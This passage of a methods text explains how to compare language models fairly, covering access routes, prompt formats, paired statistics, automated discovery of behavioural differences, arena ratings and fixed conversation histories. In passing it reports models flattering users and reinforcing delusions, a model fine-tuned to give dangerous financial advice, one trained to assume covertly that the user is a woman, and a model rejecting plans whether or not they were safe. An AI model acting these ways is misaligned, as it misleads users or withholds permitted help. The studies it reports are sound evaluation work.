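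Tools, such as web search, and the access route can also differ. Researchers mostly reach models through an API, an interface for programs, while most people use a website or app where the provider adds its own system prompt, tools and filters. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical prompts through both routes to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They switched off memory and chat history, started each trial in a fresh browser profile, and submitted each question to both routes within seconds. They disabled tools for ChatGPT and Claude. Gemini's web search couldn't be turned off, so they added an instruction not to use it. They stripped the formatting from the websites' answers and graded all answers with the same procedure.

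Accuracy was still 3.4 points higher on average through the API. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as the one between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 on the API. Neither adding publicly circulated copies of the hidden system prompts to the API requests nor changing the sampling or reasoning settings reliably closed the gap.

The gap may be smaller on complete benchmarks. Six of the nine benchmarks came from a collection that reduces 28,659 questions to 858 highly informative ones, and selecting questions this way tends to enlarge differences. Providers also rarely disclose which checkpoint their websites use, so some of the gap could come from different weights.

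Using the same route for both models is therefore necessary but may not be enough. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) held 20-turn conversations with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 about conspiracies, manic ideas and similar subjects, and graded how strongly each model flattered the user or reinforced delusions. In the chat interface, ChatGPT-4o showed about three times as much of this behaviour as ChatGPT-5. On the API, ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much as it did in the chat interface, while ChatGPT-5 showed less, so the ratio rose to about six to one or higher. These ratios are rough, since there were only 14 conversations per condition, and conversations that diverge after the first reply raise problems of their own. Even so, someone who tested both models only through the API would have greatly overestimated the improvement for people using the chat interface.

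Whether models are accessed through an API or a consumer interface can reverse their ranking. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of product recommendations, counted the web domains that chatbots displayed as sources. Gemini displayed more domains than ChatGPT through the API (661 versus 411) but fewer in the consumer interfaces (376 versus 470). The audit does not attribute these differences solely to the access route, because the providers may also configure the models differently.

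An auditor who can't query a product at scale may build a copy from the API and a system prompt. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) warns that tests on such a copy may reveal little about the product unless the auditor knows the product's underlying model and system prompt. Even then, the auditor shouldn't use the copy to judge behaviour that separate filters are supposed to change.

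Both models should also run at the same time. Kirgis and colleagues tested one API endpoint twice, two months apart, and its behaviour reversed completely.

### A test of chatbots on voting questions

A dispute before the US midterm elections in November 2026 shows why the access route matters. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had commissioned a test of seven AI products, using questions copied word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that 13.9% of the answers on voting logistics in an October sample were outdated or wrong on a stated fact. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

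Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some safeguards may have been inactive (NPR, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). The nonprofit replied that it had got comparable results on the web interface.

The objection is reasonable in principle. If the safeguards were off, Claude's error rate describes a system that few voters use, and the access route affects the gap between Claude and ChatGPT. But that gap is about 23 points, while Wang and colleagues found an average difference between routes of 3.4 points, in the opposite direction, with better answers through the API.

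But their average may be a poor guide to election questions, because they disabled web search where possible, and a search could fix an outdated answer about a deadline. A particular safeguard can also be almost absent on one route. Kirgis and colleagues found that ChatGPT-4o referred users to outside help 40 times as often in the chat interface as on the API.

The nonprofit's reply is the right kind of evidence because it compares the two routes while keeping the product the same. Its strength depends on the number of questions. With 100 questions on each route and an error rate of one in three, an ordinary unpaired comparison has a margin of error of 13 percentage points, so the results could look "comparable" even if the route had a fairly large effect. The route could explain some of the gap between Claude and ChatGPT, but probably not all of it.

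If the question is what voters read, the best design tests each product as voters use it, with its usual search and safeguards on. This design compares whole products, so a difference may come from the search engine or the system prompt as easily as from the model.

### One fixed format or each model's best

Even with everything else equal, a researcher has to decide how to word the request and what form the answer should take. The researcher can either use one format for both models or look for the format in which each model does best.

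In *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits*, Yang and Wang (2026) give an example where this choice matters a great deal. They asked 12 models for engineering calculations on steel beams and spinning disks, some under loads or speeds that would destroy the part. The correct response to these impossible designs was to decline. When the whole answer had a single status, "solved" or "cannot solve", Claude Opus 5.5 rejected all 20 impossible beams and Claude Opus 5 rejected only one. But when asked only whether a design was feasible, Opus 5 rejected every impossible design in a new set and accepted every possible one.

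The fixed format gives a correct estimate of how often software that relies on the status would accept an impossible beam, but a very poor estimate of how well Opus 5 can recognise one.

Testing both models in a single format estimates how they differ when used in that format. This suits a company that plans to swap one model for another without changing its prompts. Those prompts may favour the old model, because the company's developers adjusted them until that model worked well, but that advantage would still affect performance when the company makes the swap. Testing each model in its best format estimates the difference after someone has adapted the prompts, which is closer to what people usually mean by ability.

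However, searching for the best format can bias the comparison. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time in each of ten formats, and a researcher tries each format on a separate random sample of 200 prompts. Each score has a standard error of 3.2 points, so the highest of the ten will be about 5 points too high on average. If the other model is tested in only one format, the comparison will favor the first model by about 5 points on average.

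The remedy is to give both models the same number of attempts, choose the formats on one set of prompts, and compare the models on another. Yang and Wang's results support using new prompts, because rewording the instruction on when to decline, or changing the answer format, raised rejection rates on the original beams but not consistently on new designs.

When neither choice fits the purpose, a researcher can run several reasonable formats and report the gap in each, which is usually more informative than a single figure. A table of these gaps would have immediately shown the effect of the role prompt in LEVANTE-bench, which helped one model and hurt another. At the least, researchers should report the exact prompt, as Yang and Wang recommend.

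### How pairing sharpens the test

Pairing also makes the comparison much more precise. Let $A_i$ be 1 if model A gets prompt $i$ right and 0 if it doesn't, and define $B_i$ in the same way for model B. Over $n$ independent prompts, the difference between the two averages has the variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar B-\bar A)=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(A_i)+\mathrm{Var}(B_i)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A_i,B_i)}{n}.$$

If the models had answered separate sets of prompts, the covariance would be zero. On shared prompts, the covariance is usually positive because a prompt that is hard for one model tends to be hard for the other. Pairing therefore lowers the variance of the mean difference by twice the covariance divided by $n$.

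Suppose that both models answer the same 1,000 prompts, and A scores 70% and B 72%.

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 670 | 30 | 700 |
| A wrong | 50 | 250 | 300 |
| Total | 720 | 280 | 1,000 |

An analyst who ignores the pairing adds the two variances, 0.210 and 0.202, and gets a standard error of 2.03 points. The 2-point difference is about one standard error ($z$ = 0.99, $p$ = 0.32), and the 95% confidence interval runs from −2.0 to 6.0 points, so the analyst cannot conclude that B is better.

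The covariance is the share of prompts that both models get right minus the share expected if their results were unrelated, or 0.67 − 0.70 × 0.72 = 0.166. Subtracting twice this amount reduces the summed variance from 0.412 to 0.080 and the standard error to 0.89 points. The interval is now 0.3 to 3.7 points. Without pairing, the analyst would have needed more than 5,000 prompts per model for the same precision.

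McNemar's test reaches the same conclusion more directly. The models get the same result on 920 prompts, and these say nothing about which model is better. If the models were equally good, each of the other 80 prompts would be as likely to favour A as B, like the toss of a fair coin. With $b$ prompts that only B gets right and $c$ that only A gets right, the test statistic is

$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}=\frac{(50-30)^2}{80}=5.0,$$

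which gives a $p$-value of about 0.025. A correction for the fact that counts are whole numbers raises it to 0.034. When the models disagree on only a few prompts, it is safer to calculate the coin-toss probability exactly.

The 920 prompts still affect the size of the difference. A lead of 50 to 30 is a difference of 2 percentage points on 1,000 prompts and 20 percentage points on 100 prompts, but McNemar's statistic is 5.0 in both cases. A report should therefore include the difference and its interval as well as the $p$-value.

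The benefit of pairing depends on how much the models' errors overlap. If they overlapped only by chance, A alone would be right on 196 prompts and B alone on 216, and McNemar's statistic would be 0.97, no better than the unpaired test. Pairing is most useful for models that behave alike, such as two checkpoints from one training run, whose differences also tend to be small and therefore harder to detect. For scores other than right or wrong, such as ratings or response lengths, the analyst can take the difference on each prompt and apply a paired $t$-test.

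### Repeated samples and clustered prompts

A model can answer the same prompt correctly once and wrongly the next time. Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 researchers for *Beyond One Output* and heard repeatedly that a single output can mislead. One participant complained that an output from model A could just as well have come from model B. Many of the researchers sample five to ten outputs per prompt to get a sense of the range.

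If each model answers each of $n$ prompts $K$ times, the variance of the average difference is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(V_{\text{prompts}}+\frac{V_{\text{sampling}}}{K}\right).$$

Here $V_{\text{prompts}}$ measures how much the true difference between the models varies from prompt to prompt, and $V_{\text{sampling}}$ measures the randomness of single answers. Repeated sampling reduces only the second part. Suppose each part is half of the 0.080 in the example. Five answers per prompt would cut the standard error from 0.89 to 0.69 points, and no number of answers could bring it below 0.63. Using 5,000 different prompts with one answer each would require the same number of answers and cut the standard error to 0.40. Adding new prompts is therefore better than repeated sampling, unless prompts are scarce or the researcher wants to know about particular ones.

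Conclusions about particular prompts require repeated samples. If two runs of the same model agree on 96% of prompts, they differ on 40 in every 1,000, so many of the 80 disagreements in the example could be due to this randomness. McNemar's test remains valid because chance disagreements are equally likely to favour either model, but the 50 prompts that only B got right don't reliably show what B can do and A can't.

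Five answers to each of 1,000 prompts don't amount to 5,000 independent tests, so the simplest method is to average each model's answers to each prompt, then compare the models using the 1,000 paired differences. Wang and colleagues ran every question five times and used a bootstrap to analyse how consistent the answers were. They drew questions at random with replacement thousands of times, used the same draw for both routes, and measured how much the gap varied. This preserves the pairing and keeps all the answers to a question together.

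Different prompts can also be related, for example when ten questions concern the same document. If the difference between the models is correlated within such groups, the usual standard error is too small. With groups of $m$ prompts and a correlation of $\rho$ between the differences in a group, the variance grows by a factor of $1+(m-1)\rho$. Suppose the 1,000 prompts were ten questions on each of 100 documents, with a correlation of 0.2. The factor is then 2.8, the standard error rises from 0.89 to 1.49 points, and $z$ falls from 2.24 to 1.34, which is no longer statistically significant.

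The number of responses can greatly overstate the amount of evidence. Garg and colleagues collected 47,880 responses from only 399 original prompts, each tested in six languages, with five different notes, on four models. They used McNemar's test to compare two notes within one model and language, where each prompt occurs once per note. For analyses across languages and models, they used generalised estimating equations, a form of regression that allows for correlation among responses to the same original prompt. A bootstrap that resamples whole documents or whole original prompts also accounts for this correlation.

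### Searching for differences that nobody specified

All these tests require researchers to decide beforehand what to measure. To find unexpected differences, they can instead have a language model read both models' responses to shared prompts and propose hypotheses, such as "model B gives shorter answers". Anyone who reads enough pairs of responses will find some pattern, so researchers need to test each hypothesis on prompts that weren't used to generate it.

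Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, turned this into a procedure with three steps:

1. They group the prompts by topic, run both models on every prompt with the same sampling settings, and divide each group into two parts. All responses to one prompt stay in the same part.
2. A strong language model typically sees 20 pairs of responses from the first part and writes a hypothesis of up to 100 words about how the two models differ.
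3. A cheaper language model receives the hypothesis and one response at a time from the second part, along with its prompt but not the name of the model that wrote it. It scores from 0 to 100 how well the response fits the description of the first model.

If the hypothesis is useful, responses from the first model should get higher scores. The researchers measured this with the AUC, the probability that a random response from the first model outscores a random one from the second. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. Because 135 useless hypotheses would produce about seven false positives at the usual 5% threshold, the researchers also applied the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among the accepted hypotheses to 5%.

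The method was first tested on a known difference between two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, only one of which was told to adopt a persona. For each of 36 personas, the procedure was run on 35 groups of prompts written for other personas. On average, 34.6 of the 35 hypotheses passed, with a mean AUC of 0.94, and every run produced at least one that described the persona correctly. But only about 65% of the groups led to a correct description. The others mostly led to related but vaguer traits, which still identified the model well, with an AUC of 0.90. A hypothesis that passes therefore predicts which model wrote a response, but it may not describe the real change.

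Next, they compared each of three models before and after an intervention. The first intervention trained Llama 3.1 8B on the written reasoning of the larger model DeepSeek-R1, the second altered ten facts directly in the weights of Llama 3 8B, and the third made Llama 2 7B forget the Harry Potter books. The prompts came from three collections: Persona, with statements about 135 traits and views; BOLD, with the openings of Wikipedia sentences; and TruthfulQA, with questions that invite common misconceptions. The table gives the number of hypotheses that passed, averaged over three runs, with their mean AUC in brackets.

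| Intervention | Persona (135 hypotheses) | BOLD (50) | TruthfulQA (15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on reasoning | 108 (0.74) | 25.3 (0.70) | 12.7 (0.71) |
| Editing ten facts | 41 (0.63) | 37.3 (0.71) | 12.7 (0.71) |
| Forgetting Harry Potter | 0 | 10.0 (0.59) | 0.7 (0.58) |

The counts aren't directly comparable across rows because the number of test responses per hypothesis was 120 for the first intervention, 200 for the second and 400 for the third. More responses make smaller differences detectable. The Harry Potter comparison had the most sensitive test and still produced the fewest findings, which strengthens the evidence that the side effects were small. The 0 out of 135 result also shows that the method doesn't always report differences.

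The most surprising findings concern the model with edited facts, which often drifted to Albania, Belarus or the Soviet Union and, on some prompts, turned entertainers into political figures. One of the edits had involved Tirana, Albania's capital. A conventional test based only on the probabilities of "yes" and "no" on the Persona statements showed almost no change.

The results for the model trained on reasoning are harder to interpret. To save memory and cost, Pope and colleagues limited responses to 112 tokens. They allowed the trained model up to 196 more tokens for reasoning, which they then removed from its responses. That is a tight limit for a model trained to reason at length, so some of the step-by-step analysis they report as a difference in its answers may be reasoning that continued past the limit.

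The test also doesn't take full advantage of pairing. Both models answer the same prompts, but the judge scores each response on its own, and the statistical test treats the two sets of scores as independent samples. On TruthfulQA, the 817 questions form 15 groups of about 54, so the 120 to 400 test responses per hypothesis must include several responses to the same question. If the difference between the models varies from question to question, the TruthfulQA $p$-values are probably too small.

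Kempf and colleagues give a judge both responses to each prompt, in random order, and the judge picks the one that better fits the hypothesis, or neither. This makes the comparison fully paired. They drew 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, to generate hypotheses, and held out another 500 to test them. For each hypothesis they report its frequency, which is the share of test prompts on which the judge picks a response, and its accuracy, which is the share of those picks that match the predicted model.

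Earlier work had combined frequency and accuracy into a single score, equivalent to frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1). Kempf and colleagues show that this can give the same value to very different findings. A behaviour that appears on 10% of prompts, always in the predicted model, scores 0.1. So does one that appears on every prompt but in the predicted model only 55% of the time. McNemar's test distinguishes them. On 500 prompts, the rare behaviour splits 50 to 0, which gives a statistic of 50, and the common one splits 275 to 225, which gives a statistic of 5.

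The researchers compared two ways of generating hypotheses. In one, a language model lists the differences between each pair of responses, software groups similar differences, and the language model then summarises each group. In the other, a separate "reader" model with a sparse autoencoder processes both models' responses, and the researchers look for latents that are active more often on one model's responses than on the other's. The same reader is used for both models, so its latents describe the text and don't reveal how either model works inside.

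An earlier version of the autoencoder method gave the reader only the responses. Kempf and colleagues also include the prompt, because the meaning of an answer can depend on it. "Yes, you should do it" is harmless after a question about helping a friend and alarming after one about hurting a friend. They count a latent as active only if it is active on the response. Otherwise a latent triggered by the shared prompt would count as active for both models, hiding any difference between their responses.

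The two methods' hypotheses had similar accuracy and frequency, though the language model's were more general. For the model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the hypothesis that it gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of only 3.4%, or 17 of the 500 prompts. The hypothesis that its answers are shorter had an accuracy of 94.2% and a frequency of 82.6%, so sorting by frequency would have ranked this harmless change far above the dangerous one.

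Both methods also found that a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite used more tables than the stable version. A direct count confirmed this. Tables appeared in 13.9% of the preview's responses and 0.7% of the stable version's.

In a third test, the researchers used a version of Gemma 2 9B fine-tuned to assume, without saying so, that the user is a woman. Both methods missed this assumption, though they did report real side effects: shorter and less detailed answers. Kempf and colleagues later found that the model never stated the assumption in its responses to the WildChat prompts. Few of those prompts were likely to bring it out, and even then the behaviour was rare and inconsistent. Prompts for which the user's gender matters might have exposed the assumption, as might examining the model's activations.

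## Comparing models whose inputs cannot be made identical

Evaluators sometimes cannot send every prompt to both models. A company may have only logs in which each user talked to one model. In a public voting arena, each prompt goes to only two of perhaps a hundred models. In a long conversation, two models that start from the same prompt soon receive different inputs, because each model's input includes its own earlier replies and the user's reactions to them.

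### Reweighting usage logs

A model release often splits a log into two periods, each with a different model. In 2026, Anthropic sampled sessions with Claude Code, its programming assistant, from a window around a release so that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, could compare usage before and after. Even if the users stay the same, they may bring harder tasks to a better model, making it look worse than it is.

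Standardisation corrects for this. The analyst chooses a target mix of prompts, averages each model's results within each type of prompt, and weights the types by their shares in the target mix. Importance weighting does the same for individual prompts. Each logged prompt $x$ gets the weight

$$w(x)=\frac{P_{\text{target}}(x)}{P_{\text{source}}(x)},$$

where $P_{\text{source}}$ is the mix in the log. Take model B from the first example, which answered 92% of easy prompts and 54% of hard ones correctly. Its log has 1,000 prompts, of which 400 are easy and 600 hard, and the target is A's traffic, which is 80% easy. Easy prompts get a weight of 0.8/0.4 = 2 and hard prompts 0.2/0.6 = 1/3. B's weighted score is then 84.4%, exactly what the company would have measured by running B on A's prompts. The result is correct only if "easy" and "hard" mean the same in both logs.

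Weighting costs precision, because a few prompts with large weights can dominate the average. A common rule of thumb for the loss is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

which estimates how many unweighted prompts would be equally informative. For B's log it is 600. It falls quickly as the log moves away from the target:

| Easy prompts in B's log | Weight of an easy prompt | Weight of a hard prompt | Effective sample size |
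|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 40% | 2 | 0.33 | 600 |
| 5% | 16 | 0.21 | 78 |
| 0% | undefined | 0.20 | no estimate possible |

If 5% of the prompts in the log are easy, those 50 prompts determine four fifths of the result. If none are easy, the log contains no evidence about how B handles easy prompts, and weighting cannot supply it. Importance weighting therefore requires overlap, meaning that every kind of prompt in the target mix also occurs in the log.

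Real prompts are rarely labelled as easy or hard, but analysts can instead train a classifier to predict which log a prompt came from. If the logs are equally large and the classifier gives a prompt an 80% chance of coming from the target log, its weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4. If the classifier is nearly always right, the logs hardly overlap, and reweighting will work poorly.

The weights should depend only on things the model did not cause, which rules out most of what users write after their first message. *PersonaForge* (2026), a study of sessions with AI agents, found that users explicitly pointed out errors in 38.7% of multi-turn sessions, and 36.0% of the corrections came after the agent had used a tool. It is therefore safer to compute the weights from the first message of each session and treat everything later as part of the result.

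Weights also can't balance anything the log doesn't record, such as how much a user already knew. If the analyst still has access to both models, an easy check is to run a few hundred logged prompts through both. If the paired difference is clearly different from the weighted one, that suggests the logs differ in some unrecorded way.

### Splitting a change where two logs overlap

When some prompts occur in only one log, the two-part split into model effect and input effect breaks down, because nobody knows how the other model would have handled them. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* gets around this with its shared distribution $S$, which contains only inputs that both settings cover. The algebra, written for a single model, also works for two. If $R_A(x)$ and $R_B(x)$ are their average error rates on prompts like $x$, then

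$$\mathbb{E}_{P_B}[R_B]-\mathbb{E}_{P_A}[R_A]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_A]-\mathbb{E}_{P_A}[R_A]}_{\text{from A's inputs to shared}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_B-R_A]}_{\text{model effect on shared inputs}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{P_B}[R_B]-\mathbb{E}_S[R_B]}_{\text{from shared to B's inputs}}.$$

Suppose only B's users sent images. The middle term excludes the images, and B's errors on them go into the last term, so they don't count against B in the comparison with A. But the middle term describes only the shared prompts. If those make up a tenth of each log, it is weak evidence about the models in general.

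A small average change can also hide a large one for some users. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) searches for subgroups in which a change in inputs or outcomes has greatly worsened performance. The analyst sets the smallest subgroup and the smallest change that matter beforehand, which keeps the search from returning trivial findings. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) instead divides the change in inputs and outcomes into three steps, first a few baseline variables, then the remaining variables given the baseline, and finally outcomes given both. In chatbot logs, the baseline could be the user's language, and the second step could be the topics that speakers of each language ask about.

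*Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) uses Shapley values to divide the change among the factors. This game theory method averages each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could have changed. With only two factors, it gives the same result as Kitagawa's equal split, so it can hide a sign reversal in the same way.

Its worked example shows why the split should be based on performance and not on how different the data look. The true outcome is $\theta$ times the input plus noise, and the model predicts $\phi$ times the input. If $\theta$ moves from $\phi-1$ to $\phi+1$, the relationship between input and outcome changes a lot, but the model's squared error stays the same. The Shapley method therefore attributes no change in error to this shift, while an earlier method, which measures the distance between the old and new distributions, can give it a large value.

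### Rating models by public vote

In an arena, a user types a prompt, reads the answers of two anonymous models and votes for the better one. Both models in a vote receive the same first prompt, but each model's rating comes from votes on a different set of prompts and opponents. Random pairing balances the prompts on average, at least among models available at the same time, but not all votes come from random pairs. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) studies Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government, where 72% of decisive votes came from random pairs and 19% from pairs that users had picked.

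Most arenas turn votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model $m$ a strength $\beta_m$ and sets

$$P(\text{A beats B})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_A-\beta_B)}}.$$

This makes it possible to compare models that were never compared directly. If A beats C with odds of 2 to 1 and C beats B with odds of 3 to 1, the predicted odds of A beating B are 6 to 1. Arenas usually scale the strengths so that a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. A model with a 100-point lead would then win about 64% of votes.

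*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critique of the best-known arena, Chatbot Arena, points out that arena rankings depend on several assumptions. An important one is that a single number describes each model. If model A is better at code and model B at prose, the share of coding prompts determines which ranks higher.

The critique also led to a dispute over companies privately testing many versions of a model before a release. Picking the version with the highest score inflates the result, just as picking the best of ten prompt formats does. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena estimates the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and expects it to vanish as new votes come in. Eleven points would raise a model's chance of beating an equal opponent from 50% to 51.6%. This is small, but it can decide the order of closely ranked models.

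### Adjusting votes for length and formatting

Voters tend to prefer long answers with headings, lists and bold text. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, introduced an adjustment called style control. It adds the difference in style between the two answers to the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(\text{A beats B})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_A-\beta_B+\sum_f\gamma_f z_f)}}.$$

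Each $z_f$ measures how much more of some feature A's answer has than B's, and $\gamma_f$ measures how strongly that feature is associated with winning. For length, the calculation starts with the difference in token counts divided by their sum, so a 20-token gap counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520.

Suppose A's answers are longer than B's, and A wins 60% of votes against B, a lead of 70 points. If the extra length adds 0.25 to the exponent, the adjusted lead is 27 points, and we would expect A to win 54% of votes if the answers were equally long.

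On Chatbot Arena, the adjustment moved GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Length mattered much more than formatting. The adjusted ranking has been the default view there since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026). LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later added emoji and emotional tone to the adjustment, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes an arena that also adjusts for loading time.

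Compar:IA applies style control by default too. Zilinskas and colleagues recorded some large shifts on its live leaderboard on 27 July 2026:

| Model | Rank without style control | Rank with style control |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 47 | 1 |
| Mistral Medium 2508 | 2 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 4 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15 | 27 |

Model rankings also depend on which features an analysis adjusts for. In one analysis of the arena's votes, adjusting for formatting alone moved GPT-5.3 up 18 places. Adjusting for length, vocabulary and sentence structure as well moved it up 43 places, and 36 of the 116 models moved by at least ten.

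### Whether style is a confounder or part of the model

Li and colleagues call style a confounder, though they concede that what counts as a confounder is partly a matter of interpretation. In the usual sense, a confounder affects the result but isn't caused by the thing under study. A user's choice of topic qualifies, but the length of an answer doesn't, because the model wrote the answer. Holding length fixed therefore removes part of the model's own behavior from the comparison.

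*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) describes style control as estimating what people would prefer if every model had the same style. This estimate can be useful to a developer who plans to set the format in a system prompt. Someone choosing a chatbot to use with its default style has more reason to use the unadjusted ranking. Supporters of the adjustment can also argue that an unadjusted ranking gives companies an incentive to add decorative formatting to their models' answers.

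It is harder to tell whether the style coefficients measure the effect of style alone. Because the equation gives every model its own strength, the coefficients come mainly from votes in which a model's answer was longer or more heavily formatted than usual for that model. If a model writes more when it has more to say, the length coefficient also includes the value of the extra content, and the adjustment penalizes models with long answers too heavily. Li and colleagues give the example of written-out reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and more accurate.

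The coefficients may not carry over from one arena to another. *RSI Arena* estimated a length coefficient of 0.169 in its first stage of voting and 0.394 in its second, while Chatbot Arena published a value of 0.249 in 2024. The estimates are uncertain enough that the two stages may not really differ, but an arena should at least estimate its own coefficients.

If style were only a distraction, removing it should bring the ranking closer to tests of ability. Zilinskas and colleagues checked this with seven sets of benchmark results. For the 38 models that also had a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure that combines many benchmarks, the rank correlation was 0.717 with the unadjusted ranking, 0.703 after adjusting for formatting and 0.635 after the full adjustment. The formatting adjustment lowered the correlation on all seven, though every confidence interval included zero.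 GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium, which moved the most on the live leaderboard, had no matching score on the index. These results are inconclusive, but they don't support the idea that the adjusted ranking measures ability better.

Separating the two explanations would require an experiment that shows voters the same content with randomly assigned formatting. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend such experiments and, for now, publishing both rankings. Publishing both is sensible because no single rank adequately describes a model that is 47th on one list and first on the other.

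### What a fixed history measures

*Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey of conversational testing, distinguishes static tests, which fix the transcript in advance, from interactive ones, in which a model's replies affect what comes next. A static test shows which model replies better at a given point in a conversation, while an interactive test shows which model's conversations turn out better.

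Suppose A fails on the final request in 30% of its own conversations, and B fails in 10% of its own. If B fails in 25% of A's conversations when it takes over just before the end, then 5 points of the 20-point gap come from better final replies. The other 15 come from B's conversations having gone better up to that point. These 15 points are part of B's advantage for users because B helped create its inputs, whereas in usage logs a difference between the two models' inputs would be a nuisance. A static test on A's conversations would miss them.

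Importance weighting does not help with conversations, because the overlap between the two models' inputs disappears after a few turns. If the weights for one turn reduce the effective sample size to 60% of the actual size, and the turns are independent, ten turns reduce it to 0.6%, so a thousand conversations would have an effective sample size of about six.

A theoretical bound leads to the same conclusion. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) compares a model's average loss on its own responses with its average loss on a fixed set of responses. If the loss lies between 0 and $L_{\max}$, the two averages differ by at most $2L_{\max}$ times the total variation distance, which is the largest difference in the probability that the two sources give to any set of responses. The factor of 2 is unnecessary when the loss is never negative, as here. The same reasoning applies to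 histories. But two models almost never write the same long text, so the distance is close to its maximum of 1. The bound therefore rules out hardly anything, and the size of the gap has to be measured experimentally.

Fixing the conversation history is a very good way to test whether a model uses a particular piece of information. *DailySafe* (2026) used 60 cases, each in two versions that differed in one earlier user message. In one case the user wants to drive into a garage with a clearance of 2.10 metres, and the vehicle is either 2.26 or 2.00 metres high. The final request, the images and the assistant's earlier replies were the same in both versions. The table shows how often each model supported the plan.

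| Model | Risk present | Risk cleared | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 17.2% | 85.0% | 67.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 73.3% | 70.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.7% | 71.1% | 64.4 |
| Kimi-K3 | 12.2% | 84.4% | 72.2 |

The last column shows that the changed message affected both models about equally. Claude Opus 5.5 looks much more alert to danger than GPT-6 Sol in the first column mainly because it was less willing to go along with plans, whether or not they were safe. This would have been hard to see in free-running conversations, because the models might have asked different questions before the final request. Claude Opus 5.5 also graded the replies, which may have influenced its figures.

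### What goes wrong when a model inherits a conversation

The main weakness of a fixed history is that it attributes replies to a model that the model never wrote. *MT-Eval* (2024) measured the consequences by scoring five models twice, once after their own earlier replies and once after replies by GPT-4 that people had checked. On a task that requires following an instruction from the start of the conversation, the scores out of 10 were:

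| Model | After its own replies | After checked GPT-4 replies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.71 | 9.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 5.25 | 7.29 |
| Vicuna 13B | 4.64 | 7.32 |
| Qwen 14B | 4.43 | 7.00 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 3.21 | 7.11 |

The four weaker models' scores differed by up to 2.04 points when the conversation history contained their own replies, but by only up to 0.32 when it contained GPT-4's, and their ranking changed. Good earlier replies prevent mistakes from accumulating and give the model examples to imitate. *MT-Bench-101* (2024) uses good replies as the standard history because a model's own errors accumulate and make the conversation less coherent. This is reasonable for testing single replies, but it leaves out the accumulated errors that users encounter.

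Removing the earlier replies doesn't produce a neutral test either. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) replayed the user's messages from 2,973 conversations with five models, but replaced every model reply before the last with the word "Acknowledged". The average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by only 0.027, but four of the models improved while DeepSeek V3.2's score fell by 0.149. Using this history to compare DeepSeek with any of the other four would therefore shift the gap between their scores by at least 0.149.

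The effect isn't just due to shorter conversations. In a subset of 264, the researchers repeated the word until each replacement was as long as the original reply, and the gain was 0.068 instead of 0.069. In agent tasks, even the presence of a history can matter. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents handled harmful requests on one benchmark more safely after a long history. The average gain was 23% when the history contained full interactions and 14% when the agent's replies in it were empty.

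Conversations with older models can also serve as a fixed history. Anthropic has new models continue real conversations about suicide and self-harm that older Claude models sometimes handled badly. In 2026, it tested Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview in a similar way on conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear. These are demanding tests of whether a model can correct a conversation that has gone wrong, but they can't show how often a new model would get into such a conversation by itself. They can also exaggerate the improvement over the older models, because the conversations were selected for those models' failures.

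A model may also notice the substitution. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, researchers asked Claude Opus 4.5 about inserted replies that contradicted its preferences, and it recognised 9% to 35% of them, with no false alarms. Models often returned to their usual behaviour without mentioning the inserted text. If one model does this more than another, comparing them on the same history partly measures how each responds to tampering.

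### Studies that ran both kinds of test

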